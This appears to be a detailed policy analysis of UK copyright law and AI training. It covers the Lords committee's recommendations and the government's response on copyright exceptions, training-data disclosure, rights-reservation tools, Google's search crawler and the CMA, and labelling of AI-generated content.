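The Committee had welcomed the coming assessment, but it concluded, without waiting for the results, that sacrificing Britain's creative capacity for speculative gains from AI would be "a poor bet". In paragraph 58 it compared the AI sector's contribution of around £12 billion in 2024 with the creative industries' £124 billion in 2023. Only £2.2 billion of the AI total came from dedicated AI firms, and the rest came from companies that also do other business. The creative industries employed 2.4 million people and the AI sector about 86,000.

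The two categories overlap because official statistics count IT, software and computer services, a group that includes many AI developers, as a creative industry. According to the UK government, this group produced £62 billion of the creative industries' £146 billion in 2024. Without it, the creative total would be £84 billion, still about seven times the size of the AI sector. The creative industries therefore do not have a single interest, since some software companies would gain from an exception that cost novelists money.

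The bigger problem is that the effect of changing the law cannot be judged from the size of a sector, because none of the options would abolish either sector. Suppose an exception raised the AI sector's output by 5%, or about £590 million. The country would gain overall if the exception also lowered creative output by 0.1%, or £124 million, but would lose if it lowered creative output by 1%, or £1.24 billion. The Committee is right that even a small percentage loss would be expensive in such a large sector, but nobody knows what the percentages would be.

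Ministers would need an estimate of how each option changes the output of the whole economy, compared with leaving the law alone. Lost licence fees are a poor measure of this. Suppose the Bristol start-up would have paid the photographer £3,000 for her pictures. Under a broad exception, she loses £3,000 and the start-up saves £3,000, so the country is no richer or poorer. If an American company training in Britain would have paid her instead, the country loses the money. If the start-up would have abandoned its product because it could not afford the licences, the exception adds the value of that product.

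A full estimate would also include the pictures the photographer stops taking because they no longer pay, and any change in the price and quality of AI tools for everyone else. Officials did reach a view on one part of this, expecting foreign developers to capture most of the licensing income that British copyright owners would lose under option 2, which counts against that option.

Someone who thinks creators have a right to control their work may reject an exception even if a good estimate of this kind shows that it would make the country richer.

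### Evidence on investment and on creators' income

The Committee's argument that nobody had convincingly shown an exception would bring much investment was better than its comparison of sizes. The most specific estimate came from work by the consultancy Europe Economics with the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which Meta cited in its evidence. Britain would attract $6.4 billion of AI investment in 2025 with an exception for commercial data mining, according to this estimate, and between $1.9 billion and $3.2 billion without one. For the estimate to be right, at least half of the $6.4 billion would have to depend on this one rule.

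That estimate seems high. In the survey for the analysis, 66% of respondents said they would take projects abroad if other countries protected data mining and Britain did not, but people in the AI industry have an obvious reason to say so. The Committee also noted that the analysis covered only investment in activities that rely heavily on data mining and did not count any loss to the creative industries.

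Other evidence suggests that copyright is one obstacle among several. Antony Walker of techUK told the Committee that copyright, energy prices and access to capital were "of pretty equal relevance". The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre found "little evidence that copyright is the main reason" AI companies base key operations elsewhere. The UK government cited survey data in which around one in three British AI start-ups were considering relocating. Over a quarter gave better funding and access to a larger market as the main reasons, and just over 10% mentioned regulation.

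British companies' share of the world's notable AI models fell from around 11% in 2010–14 to around 3% in 2020–24, and to zero in 2025. Officials thought copyright was probably a barrier to training the most advanced models in the UK, but also mentioned computing power and energy costs. The only relevant exception Parliament added during those years, for non-commercial research, loosened the law, so a change in the law cannot explain the decline. The existing law may still have become a bigger obstacle as training came to require more data. The AI sector as a whole more than doubled its output in 2024 without a broader copyright exception.

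There is more direct evidence that creators are losing income. The Committee heard that more than 58% of photographers in one survey had lost work to generative AI. In a survey of authors, 86% said AI had reduced their earnings and 57% no longer saw writing as a sustainable career. A report from the Independent Society of Musicians estimated that musicians face income cuts of 40% to 50% because of fewer commissions. A study for an international confederation of authors' and composers' societies predicted that music and audiovisual creators worldwide would lose a total of €22 billion by 2028.

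Some of the evidence comes from sources other than creators' own accounts. The streaming service Deezer, using its own detection tool, counted 60,000 wholly AI-generated tracks uploaded each day in January 2026, or 39% of all uploads. That was double the number in September 2025. The communications regulator Ofcom described how Google's direct answers give people less reason to visit publishers' sites, which threatens publishers' income from advertising and subscriptions.

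These figures are rough. Creators' organisations supplied most of the surveys, and people who have lost work may be more likely to respond. The Deezer figures count uploads, which don't show how much people listen to them. But reports of lost work come from several professions, and it would be surprising if cheap substitutes had no effect on commissions. The Committee was justified in treating the harm as real, even though its size is uncertain.

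It is much less clear how far British copyright law could prevent that harm. A photographer can lose a commission to an image generator trained in California whether or not Britain creates an exception for training in Britain. Only option 1, which would apply British rules to imported models, might help her much, and a fully licensed generator could still take her customers. The UK government called the effect of copyright changes on AI's ability to replace human work "highly uncertain". The surveys of lost work are therefore good evidence that creators need help, but weaker evidence against an exception, because they do not measure licence income, which an exception would most directly threaten.

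### The case for waiting and the case for deciding

The government's best reason for waiting is litigation abroad. A broad exception created now could do far more damage than expected if American courts later required licences, and the exception would be hard to undo once developers had trained models on the works. The EU's transparency rules are new, and evidence of how they work could improve any British version.

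A minority of the Committee's witnesses also wanted caution. The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre saw a "real risk" that hasty reform would have unintended results. Alina Trapova, a copyright academic at University College London, urged policymakers to "slow down".

But these reasons are weaker objections to a decision to keep the present law, and they could apply indefinitely. American cases can take years to get through the appeal courts, and AI and other countries' rules will keep changing. Without a deadline or a list of the evidence that would be enough, ministers could give the same answer every year.

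The UK government also gave a weaker reason for delay, that there is "no consensus" on how to meet its objectives. More research will not resolve the disagreement between UK Music and OpenAI, which is about whether developers should need permission at all. The Committee told ministers to accept that no solution would satisfy everyone. Liz Kendall had already said in her evidence that "not everybody will get everything".

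The Committee wanted a quick decision because, it said, uncertainty had "stalled both licensing and investment". Most of the evidence for this came from rightsholders. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association said the government had been "complicit in creating uncertainty", and that developers had exploited it. The British Copyright Council blamed the uncertainty on the long consultation and the continued suggestion of a copyright exception. Meta also asked for "legal clarity and certainty", although it wanted a different law.

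The UK government found that the licensing market was growing and expected this to continue without intervention. The AI sector was also expanding quickly, so "stalled" is probably too strong a word for either. Delay in deciding could still have slowed both. Officials noted that legal disputes discourage developers from investing in ways of buying content that a court ruling might make obsolete. The prospect of a new copyright exception has probably had a similar effect.

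A British decision would remove only the part of this uncertainty that ministers control, because American courts will rule on their own timetable. Ministers could have ruled out both broad exceptions for a fixed period while continuing to study a narrower one for research. That would have given companies a reason to buy licences now without committing the government to a reform it did not yet understand.

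The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, two days before the response, did not suggest that the government was in a hurry. Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) called the absence of an AI bill "conspicuous", and SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found only targeted measures affecting AI elsewhere in the programme. One of these, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would let businesses test new products, including AI, in real-world settings under controlled conditions.

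Although there is no bill, ministers could still meet the March 2027 deadline by deciding to keep the present law, which would require no legislation. They can also introduce bills that the King's Speech did not mention. But if they decide to create an exception or make disclosure compulsory, Parliament would probably not change the law until well after the deadline.

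## Disclosure of what AI models were trained on

If ministers keep the present law, British rightsholders will have rights that many of them cannot use, because AI developers do not have to tell anyone which works they copied. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called disclosure of training material, or *input transparency*, "the key battleground" in building a licensing market. It made three requests:

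- a framework for reporting on training data that goes further than voluntary practice and the EU's high-level summaries (paragraph 116);
- legal duties on large developers, with a regulator, to be chosen by ministers, that would set reporting formats, monitor compliance and enforce the rules (paragraph 117);
- work on whether commercial developers should also have to give that regulator more detailed information in confidence (paragraph 118).

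The government agreed that disclosure helps rightsholders but did not commit to requiring it by law. It promised to publish a review of how creators can control their works online, but had not done so by mid-October 2026.

### Why rightsholders need to know

A rightsholder who sues for infringement has to prove the copying. This is harder for AI training than for a plagiarised novel, which anyone can buy and compare with the original. Developers copy training material in private, and the finished model often shows no sign of it.

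A recent EU case illustrates the problem. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot, and a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice about how Gemini's models were trained and about the chatbot's answers. Szpunar (2026) advised the court in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that the training questions were inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained the models on the publisher's articles. Szpunar considered the questions about the answers admissible because the chatbot had presumably used the articles to produce them. The opinion does not bind the court.

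Rightsholders can try to get evidence that a model was trained on their work by prompting it until it repeats that work. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that license their training data, told the Committee that this "takes time and does not always work". Researchers have extracted near-verbatim copies of entire books from some models, but they needed specialist methods. Google and Microsoft said that newer systems are designed to avoid repeating works in this way. Rightsholders generally want models to stop repeating their works, but as developers get better at preventing it, evidence of training becomes harder to find.

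A developer may have to disclose its records once a case is under way, but this is expensive, and the rightsholder has to start the case without knowing what the records contain. The Copyright Licensing Agency told the Committee that litigation already costs too much for many creators. Unlike US law, UK law has no fixed awards for each infringed work, so a British author could spend a great deal on a case and recover little more than the licence fee for one book.

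Secrecy also weakens rightsholders when they negotiate. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS) said rightsholders need to know "what we are licensing and what the value of that licence is". A developer that can use a work unnoticed has little reason to pay for it. Newton-Rex knew of investors who had refused to back companies that licensed their data, because their costs would be higher than those of rivals that did not. His evidence is second-hand and he supports licensing, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

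Disclosure would give rightsholders some evidence, though not every rightsholder would have a winning case. A photographer who learned that a developer had copied her pictures in California would normally have to rely on American law, but she could get advice on a claim there or use the evidence to ask for payment.

### The rules in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. A template issued in July 2025 sets out what they must include, as the UK government explained in the March report:

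- the kinds of data (text, images, video and so on), how much of each they used and when they obtained it;
- the main public datasets, with a link and description for any large one;
- the crawlers that collected material, what they were for and what type of content they obtained;
- whether the provider used data from its own customers or synthetic data, which is data that an AI system has generated.

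Providers do not have to list individual works or give away trade secrets.

The duty took effect in August 2025, but the EU could not enforce it for the first year. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, started enforcing it on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can seek fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies had asked for more time, but EU legislators kept the August date when they agreed other changes to the Act, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have a longer transition, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

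*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, December) reported that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). So officials are using their powers, but it is too early to tell whether the public summaries help rightsholders.

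The EU also has a *model documentation form*, which is part of a voluntary code of practice and is not published. Developers use it to describe their training methods, the types of data they used, the number of data points and whether the data came from crawling, public datasets or licences. The information is for the AI Office, national authorities and businesses that build on the model, all of whom must keep it confidential. The Committee had this form in mind when it made its third request.

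Among US states, the UK government examined only California in detail. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The summary must give the datasets' sources and owners, and state whether they contain copyright material and whether the developer bought or licensed them. A photographer could not learn from this whether a dataset contains her pictures. The law has no specific rules on crawlers.

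Both laws cover companies that offer models in the EU or California, wherever those companies are based. The summaries are public, so British rightsholders already get some information from them.

### What witnesses wanted developers to disclose

More than 90% of respondents to the government's consultation agreed that developers should disclose the sources of their training material. AI companies mostly supported this in principle too, so the disagreement is about how much detail to give and whether to make disclosure compulsory.

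The Creative Rights in AI Coalition told the Committee that the EU's summaries lacked "any granularity that would be useful to rightsholders". Many creative organisations wanted developers to name every work. One of the most specific proposals came from DACS, another visual artists' organisation called PICSEL, and the think tank Convocation Research and Design Labs. They wanted developers to publish:

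- the sources and owners of each dataset, including any used to generate synthetic data, with web addresses for public sources;
- details of each work, such as an image's size, labels and metadata (information attached to the file, such as the artist's name);
- when the developer collected the data, where it keeps the dataset and in which region it trained the model;
- the legal basis for using each dataset, and the steps taken to comply with UK copyright law;
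- how much each source contributed to the training;
- any outside suppliers of data, and the crawlers or other tools that collected it.

Getty Images might not have spent money on its UK claim about training if Stability AI had been required to disclose where it trained its model.

Some witnesses also wanted companies to report how particular training data shapes a model's output. This request is much harder to meet than the others. A developer can look up what it downloaded, but each work influences the model's weights only slightly, and there is no simple record of that influence.

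The British Copyright Council proposed that if a developer did not publish a report on the works it used, a court should presume that it had used the claimant's work unless the developer proved otherwise. This could work even without an active regulator, but a company with poor records might have to pay for works it never copied. The Committee did not include the proposal in its recommendations.

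### One dataset under three regimes

Suppose a large developer trains a chatbot on 30 million documents, and three of them are by the same novelist. Her first novel is in a free public dataset of 150,000 books. Her second is one of 20,000 e-books the developer obtained from a private supplier. The third document is a short story that the developer's crawler copied from her website.

The Committee wanted more detail than the EU requires but did not say exactly how much. The middle column below assumes that developers would have to list individual works, as many creative organisations wanted.

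| The novelist's work | EU public summary | Detailed public report | Confidential filing with a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First novel, in the public dataset | She learns the dataset's name and gets a link to it, and can look for her book if the dataset is still online | She finds the title, and where and when the developer got it | She sees nothing herself, but could ask the regulator whether the novel is listed |
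| Second novel, from the private supplier | She may learn that the developer used books, but not which ones | She finds the title, the supplier and the legal basis the developer relied on | As above |
| Short story, from her website | She learns the crawler's name and purpose, and can check her site's access records for visits | She finds the page's address and the date of copying | As above |

The EU summary might be enough for the first novel. Books3, a dataset of pirated books that has featured in several American lawsuits, was part of a larger collection called the Pile. An author who knew that a company had trained on the Pile could similarly look for her titles in Books3. This only works while outsiders can inspect the dataset, and Books3 has since been taken down.

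The EU summary is little help with the second novel. The novelist might suspect that her book was among the 20,000, but she could not check. The crawler information is more useful, but a crawler's visit to her website would show only that the developer had collected the story, and developers do not train on everything they collect.

The confidential filing would help the novelist only if it contained enough detail. A filing like the EU's form might show only that the developer obtained some books from a public dataset and others from a supplier, so the regulator could not tell her whether either novel was included. The Committee hoped that rightsholders could ask the regulator whether a developer had used their work. Britain would need a searchable list of works for that, which is a much bigger demand than the EU's form. The novelist could then get an answer without competitors seeing the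 whole dataset. Ministers would also have to decide whether she could use the answer in court.

Some respondents to the government's consultation suggested a different compromise, in which developers would publish a list of the databases they used and give details of individual works to rightsholders who asked. They modelled this on the subject access request, which lets people find out what information an organisation holds about them under data protection law. This would spare a regulator from handling every query, but rightsholders would have to trust developers to search properly and answer honestly.

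### The developers' objections

Technology companies objected most strongly to naming individual works. Roxanne Carter of Google told the Committee that a list of every web address would be "too vast, even for Google". In reply, the Committee cited evidence that companies already keep much of the necessary information. Newton-Rex said that disclosure would involve "no extra process". Andres Guadamuz said that disclosing every page or item would be technically demanding, but that developers could feasibly keep records of their data sources.

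A developer that has downloaded 30 million documents must at some point have had a file name or web address for each of them. Working out who owns them is much harder, because the UK has no copyright register, metadata is often missing or wrong, and one web page can contain text, photographs and song lyrics with different owners. Parliament could avoid much of this difficulty by making developers disclose what they copied and leaving rightsholders to search for their own works.

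The second objection was cost. techUK expected detailed reporting to be expensive, and the Startup Coalition called the level of detail "impossible for startups to meet". It told the government that automated disclosure would be hard to do accurately, so staff would have to check the results. But techUK acknowledged that a minority of its members thought well-designed rules based on existing company practice might not cost too much. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, told the government that documentation is not an undue burden if developers have the right tools.

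The Committee tried to limit the cost by asking for statutory duties only on large developers, and for care to avoid burdening smaller British firms. This is sensible, but some rightsholders would lose out. For example, a Bristol start-up that copied a photographer's 3,000 pictures might have to disclose very little, and she might never find out.

OpenAI's main concern was trade secrets. It said that developers invest heavily in choosing and refining their data, and that publishing the details would change the competition between them. This is a good objection to disclosing how much weight a developer gives to each source, since a rival could copy the weighting, but a weaker one to telling an author that her novel was in the dataset. The Committee suggested confidential filings to protect developers' commercial interests.

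Google and OpenAI also warned that disclosure could create security risks. For example, an attacker who knew which sites a developer collected data from could plant harmful material there. The Committee did not address this concern separately, but a confidential filing would reduce the risk.

techUK argued that very long disclosures could make it harder for small rightsholders to find out what developers had used. A good search tool would solve most of this problem. DACS and its partners had also asked that disclosures be understandable to people without legal or technical training.

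The Committee was "persuaded" that a solution for both sides was feasible and asked the government to help the two sides find it. The evidence it heard supports this quite well for lists of sources and files, but less well for complete lists of works and their owners, which even a willing developer might be unable to produce.

### Best practice or a legal duty

In May 2025, a year before the response, the House of Lords voted decisively for a transparency measure in the data bill to make disclosure compulsory. The Commons overturned it on grounds of financial privilege, its primacy over measures that involve public money. Baroness Kidron described this in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate* (2025) and offered a revised amendment that would have used the government's upcoming report to decide how disclosure should work.

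The government said in its response that it would work towards best practice. Eleonora Rosati, a professor of intellectual property law at Stockholm University, had told the Committee that "a voluntary obligation is no obligation". According to Wired-Gov, Baroness Keeley objected that the government's approach "will not promote licensing, drive compliance or enable robust enforcement".

The UK government says most major AI companies publish information about their crawlers although British law does not require it, which is some evidence that voluntary disclosure can work. But a developer risks little by naming its crawlers, whereas a list of the works it copied could help rightsholders sue the developer. An earlier British attempt to agree a voluntary code on AI and copyright also failed.

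Keeley is probably right that guidance alone would not persuade reluctant companies. Alina Trapova told the Committee that AI companies appeared to be following the EU's voluntary code, although she had been "very sceptical" of it. She explained that companies that sign the code are presumed to have met the copyright-related duties in the AI Act, so signing is an easy way to comply with the law. British best practice would have no legal duty behind it, so developers would have less reason to follow it.

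The Committee did not say who would enforce a legal duty to disclose. Liz Kendall had told it that Ofcom might not have the resources. In 2023 Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had recommended that the Intellectual Property Office give AI companies clearer guidance and coordinate intelligence on systematic infringement by AI. CREATe suggested duties that rightsholders could enforce themselves, to avoid some of the bureaucracy. That would save public money, but creators who cannot afford to sue for infringement might not be able to afford to enforce these duties either. In March the government said it would consider regulatory oversight of disclosure if it introduced legislation.

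### What the government promised

Lisa Nandy had suggested a firmer answer in her evidence to the Committee. She saw a strong role for government in introducing transparency requirements, which she said industry could not do itself, and added, "We have committed to this as a Government". She and Kendall also indicated they were willing to consider confidential disclosure.

The response did not commit to a legal duty to disclose training data. According to Slaughter and May, the government said that more transparency had broad support but that views varied widely on how to achieve it, including how detailed disclosures should be. It also said it would keep monitoring the effects of rules elsewhere, such as the EU's, and publish its review of creators' controls, but it gave no publication date. The review will cover best practice on disclosure, as well as technical standards and tools. Wiggin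 reports that it is meant to help the government decide whether there are gaps it should address.

According to SCL, the government worried that disclosure could be costly for smaller companies or push AI training overseas. The cost to smaller companies is a reason to exempt them or give them simpler rules, as the Committee had proposed, but not a strong reason to exempt Google or OpenAI. The worry about training moving overseas applies to a duty that covers only models trained in Britain. Large developers already train their general-purpose models abroad, so such a duty would miss much of that work and might discourage the training that still takes place in Britain. If the duty instead applied to every large company that sells AI in Britain, companies could not avoid it by moving their training, though some might delay or withhold products.

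Enforcement in the EU had not begun when the government responded in May, so waiting could show which parts of the training data summaries rightsholders use. But ministers will learn little from the EU about whether developers can list individual works, because the EU's public disclosure rules do not require them to. Ministers could find out sooner by asking a few developers to test a searchable list on one dataset.

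### The petition and the delayed review

In the petition *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan asked for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyright works they used, in enough detail for creators to identify their own. The petition opened on 29 April 2026 and had 10,463 signatures by late August. That is more than the 10,000 needed for a government reply, but fewer than the 100,000 at which Parliament considers a debate.

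In its reply of 27 August, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade repeated that greater transparency can help rightsholders. It said the review was considering what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. The review would inform whether the government had a role, and would consider "proposals such as the statutory transparency duty". The department said any requirement would have to be useful, workable and proportionate.

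This leaves a legal duty possible, but ministers did not promise one or say when they would decide. They also repeated their condition for changing copyright law, but the Alliance for Intellectual Property and the Creative Rights in AI Coalition had told the Committee that Parliament could make disclosure compulsory without changing it. Under that approach, developers would have to report what they had trained their models on, and existing copyright law would still determine whether they had needed permission.

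The review was still unpublished on 13 October, when Dame Caroline Dinenage wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for the creative industries, to ask when it would appear. In the letter, published by the House of Commons, she requested a reply by 30 October. By early December there was no sign of the review or a public answer.

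## Tools for controlling use of works, and labels on AI output

Disclosure would help rightsholders find out what developers have copied. Many rightsholders also want to state in advance what developers may copy, and want AI-generated work labelled so that customers can tell it apart from theirs. In paragraph 203, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked the government to support open standards for reserving rights, recording where works come from and labelling AI output. It wanted industry to lead, but asked ministers to consider a law requiring developers and platforms to label wholly AI-generated content. In paragraph 204, it asked for enforceable expectations that major platforms and AI providers help users understand what they can and cannot learn from a label.

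Ministers supported tools developed by the market and promised a taskforce on labelling. They did not commit to a labelling law or any new duty on platforms. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the taskforce had met or reported.

### Instructions for crawlers

Most tools rightsholders have today apply to a whole website or a section of one. The main one is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner names crawlers and lists the pages each should not visit. Owners have long used it to manage how search engines index their sites. The Bristol photographer could use it to allow a search engine's crawler and disallow one that collects training data.

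A robots.txt file has no effect on a crawler whose operator ignores it. Researchers have found that most AI crawlers run by large companies follow robots.txt, but some operators disregard it or disguise their crawlers. In 2025, the internet services company Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers. Perplexity disputed this.

The instructions are also crude. An owner can use robots.txt to say who may fetch a page, but not what they may do with it afterwards. Several newer tools try to fix this:

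- TDMRep, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, lets owners reserve their data mining rights under EU law and link to their licensing terms.
- Really Simple Licensing lets owners set out legal terms that a crawler can read when it tries to collect something.
- Cloudflare's software blocks AI crawlers outright, and the company is testing a scheme in which publishers charge for each visit.

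Blocking does not depend on the crawler's operator being honest, although Cloudflare still has to recognise a disguised crawler.

OpenAI, Google and Meta told the Committee that robots.txt and TDMRep were effective, simple and widely adopted. That description is reasonable for a newspaper that publishes mostly on its own site, but poor for creators whose work appears mainly on other people's sites, because, as Ed Newton-Rex pointed out, the platform controls the robots.txt file on those sites.

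### Signals that stay with a picture

Other tools work on the individual file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, has a standard for *signed metadata*, also called content credentials. This is a record inside the file of who made the file and how they edited it, and the owner can add that they do not want the file used for AI training. A cryptographic signature lets software detect tampering with the record, but it does not prove that the signer owns the copyright.

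A *watermark* is an invisible change to the picture itself that software can read as an identifier. A *fingerprint* is a code that software calculates from the picture's appearance, without changing the picture, and checks against a registry for a close match. Software can use either to find the owner's details after somebody has removed the metadata.

John Collomosse, a professor of computer vision at the University of Surrey, recommended combining metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. Lisa Nandy told the Committee that members of a government working group had asked for a similar "triple-lock".

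Suppose the photographer uses all of these tools for one picture. A magazine buys a licence and puts the picture on its website. A reader then posts a screenshot of it on social media.

| Tool | On her website | On the magazine's page | In the screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Keeps out crawlers whose operators follow it | Only the magazine's file applies | Only the platform's file applies |
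| Signed metadata | Her refusal is in the picture file | Survives if the magazine's software keeps metadata | Gone, because a screenshot is a new file |
| Watermark | Readable with the right detector | Probably still readable | Often readable, unless cropping or compression has damaged it |
| Fingerprint | Matches her entry in the registry | Still matches | Usually matches, unless someone has altered the picture heavily |

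Watermarks and fingerprints last longest, but they are useful only if developers check for them. A developer with a billion pictures would have to run each one through the right detectors and search for it in a registry that most photographers had joined. No British law requires developers to do this. Similar pictures, such as two photographers' shots from the same spot at dawn, might also cause false matches.

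OpenAI said that a standard adopted now will not help with copies already in circulation. This is true of metadata and watermarks, but the photographer could register a fingerprint of her picture today and match it to copies made years ago. None of the tools would remove the picture from a model already trained on it.

Writers have fewer options than photographers for recording the origin of their work. OpenAI called text the hardest medium for this, because plain text has no universal file format and watermark detectors make many mistakes. Microsoft said information about origin does not reliably survive when programmers reuse or compile code.

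Works with several owners cause another problem. Oliver Ilott, a senior AI official, gave the example of a blogger who quotes a novel in a review. The novelist may have opted out of AI training, but the blog's metadata will not show that part of the page belongs to someone else.

### Why the Committee called an opt-out unworkable

Under an opt-out, either the copyright owner or the AI developer bears the risk that an objection gets lost. For example, a photographer might opt out, and a reader might then post a screenshot of her picture without the opt-out signal. If developers need to respect only the signals they find with each copy, she loses control of the picture. If her objection applies to every copy, a developer could infringe copyright by using a picture that carried no warning.

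The Committee concluded that existing tools were "fragmented, poorly understood and place an unreasonable burden on individual creators". The Society of Authors said writers could not be expected to monitor their work across so many electronic formats, and the Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre found "extremely low" awareness of the tools. Creative organisations had an interest in saying this, but OpenAI, which wanted a broad exception, also described "significant implementation challenges" in the EU. It said copyright owners there reserve their rights in so many different ways that developers may struggle to tell which works are off limits. Nandy admitted that the opt-out had problems the government "had not anticipated or fully understood" before its consultation.

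The Committee also called machine-readable reservations an "essential component" of a licensing market. This is consistent with rejecting the opt-out. If developers need permission by default, a photographer keeps her rights even when a picture loses its metadata, and a law-abiding developer cannot use that picture without permission.

The Committee did, however, find the combination of metadata, watermarks and fingerprints "particularly promising". If most creators used a shared registry and developers had to check it, the photographer could opt out once for nearly every copy of her picture. That would answer much of the Committee's practical objection to an opt-out, but nobody has yet shown that such a registry works across the whole web.

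### The government's answer on tools

The UK government acknowledged in March that current tools do not meet all rightsholders' needs and that adoption and compliance are a problem. It proposed to keep reviewing whether regulation is needed. In the response, according to Slaughter and May, it promised to work with experts and others on best practice and the adoption of "market-led tools and standards". The review of creators' controls, which is still unpublished, is also meant to cover technical standards.

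This meets the part of paragraph 203 about supporting industry standards, at least in words. DECaDE, a research centre that Collomosse directs, welcomed the response in *Government Response to Lords’ Inquiry on AI and Copyright*, saying it reinforced the importance of licensing, transparency and technical standards. The centre had co-written a 2025 report calling for a framework built on such standards, so it had reason to be pleased that ministers endorsed them. But best practice does not fix the main weakness of the existing tools, which is that developers can ignore them.

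### Google Search and AI summaries

Publishers that want to keep their articles out of AI products can block most AI companies' crawlers with little downside. But witnesses told the Committee that Google uses one crawler, Googlebot, both to index pages for ordinary search and to collect material for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. A newspaper that blocks Googlebot disappears from search, but if it allows the crawler, readers may get their answer from the summary and never visit the newspaper's site.

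Since 2023, Google has offered a separate control, Google-Extended, which it said let publishers opt out of model training without affecting their search ranking. Publishers said it did not solve the problem with AI Overviews. Cloudflare's figures suggest that publishers depend heavily on Google. About 8% fully blocked its crawler, while 78% blocked ChatGPT's and 80% blocked Anthropic's.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law, gained power over this in October 2025 when it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search. The designation lets it impose *conduct requirements*, binding rules for one company. As of early November 2026, they stood as follows:

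- **AI features:** The CMA ordered Google in early June to let publishers opt out of AI search features and to attribute their content more clearly, as Southern (2026), in *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*, reported. Publishers can do this without losing their search ranking, according to Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*.
- **Ranking and data:** Later in June the CMA added a requirement to rank businesses fairly and another to let users transfer their search data to authorised third parties, according to Telecompaper's *CMA imposes new fair ranking, data portability requirements on Google Search*.
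- **User choice:** This requirement was still a proposal. The CMA published the responses to its consultation on 26 October, according to CMA's *Google’s general search services* (2026), and was still analysing them on 5 November, as Wraight (2026), in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*, reported.

The Committee had welcomed the CMA's plans but wanted publishers to control separately whether their pages are used for search, used for AI training or retrieved to answer questions. The News Media Association wanted Google to use separate crawlers, which the CMA's January proposals did not require. With a single crawler, Google still collects the page, and the publisher has to trust Google to apply the right setting. But the CMA's requirement is enforceable, unlike robots.txt.

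An opt-out is also more practical for AI summaries than for training. Google takes the article from the publisher's own site, so a setting on that site applies to the copy Google uses, and a publisher that changes its mind can affect future summaries. The photographer gains less because, if her picture is on the magazine's page, the magazine decides whether to opt out.

The CMA suggested publishers would be in a stronger position to negotiate payment from Google, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out Of AI Search* (2026). This is probably true of a newspaper with an exclusive investigation, but if twenty newspapers report the same football result and one opts out, Google can summarise the other nineteen. According to Stan, Google plans to offer the controls worldwide, which could make it easier for publishers to opt out in larger numbers.

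### What viewers can learn from a label

A visible AI label is usually an icon or a few words beside a picture or video. Hidden signals let software recognise AI output even when viewers can't see any sign of it. Google's SynthID, for example, adds watermarks to AI-generated images, audio, text and video. Platforms can use these signals to decide when to show a visible label. LinkedIn already displays signed metadata so users can check whether someone made or changed an image with AI.

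The Committee wanted labels partly to protect consumers and partly to help human creators compete. Anna Ganley, chief executive of the Society of Authors, described AI-generated "copycat" books that online shops list without saying how they were made, leaving readers "duped and disappointed". A label would help readers who want books by human authors, but it would do less for a photographer whose customers only want the cheapest picture.

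Labels can also mislead. Ofcom warned of an "implied truth effect", in which people assume that anything without a label is authentic. In its research, 59% of users said they might not trust content with an AI label, so a label could lead people to distrust an accurate AI-generated diagram. Google told the Committee that AI-generated content isn't necessarily deceptive and that people can deceive others without using AI. For example, an old photograph of a flood presented as new would have no AI label.

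It is also hard to decide how much AI use should trigger a label. If the photographer types a prompt and publishes the result, the image is wholly AI-generated. If she photographs the bridge and uses AI to remove a lamp post, it is AI-assisted. Many respondents to the UK government's consultation wanted labels on wholly AI-generated content and a more flexible approach to AI-assisted content. The Committee likewise limited its proposed legal duty to wholly AI-generated content.

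That limit makes sense because AI tools are now common in editing software, and a label on every retouched photograph would soon mean very little. But the duty would miss many of the deepfakes the Committee was worried about. If someone used AI to add a gun to a real photograph of a politician, the image would not need a label because it would not be wholly AI-generated. A better test might be whether AI has materially changed what the picture appears to show, though platforms would find this harder to apply automatically.

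Witnesses disagreed about who should add the label. The British Copyright Council wanted to require it of anyone who makes AI output available to consumers. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers wanted the duty to fall mainly on major platforms and AI providers. Her approach is more practical for dealing with deliberate deception, since fraudsters will not label their own output.

Meta warned that detailed rules could freeze the technology at its current stage. The Committee partly agreed, and said that any law should avoid prescribing specific technical solutions. CREATe suggested focusing on proving that genuine material is genuine, and placing more of the burden of checking on platforms.

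On 6 October the government announced a trial of content credentials on some of its own official material, described in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. Anyone can put a file into a free online tool to check who made it and whether they used AI. This should help journalists and fact-checkers, but few people scrolling through social media will stop to use a separate tool, and the tool will find nothing if the platform has removed the metadata.

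### Labelling rules abroad

The EU and South Korea legally require AI-generated content to be labelled, but the UK does not, as RPC's *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content* (2026) confirmed in March.

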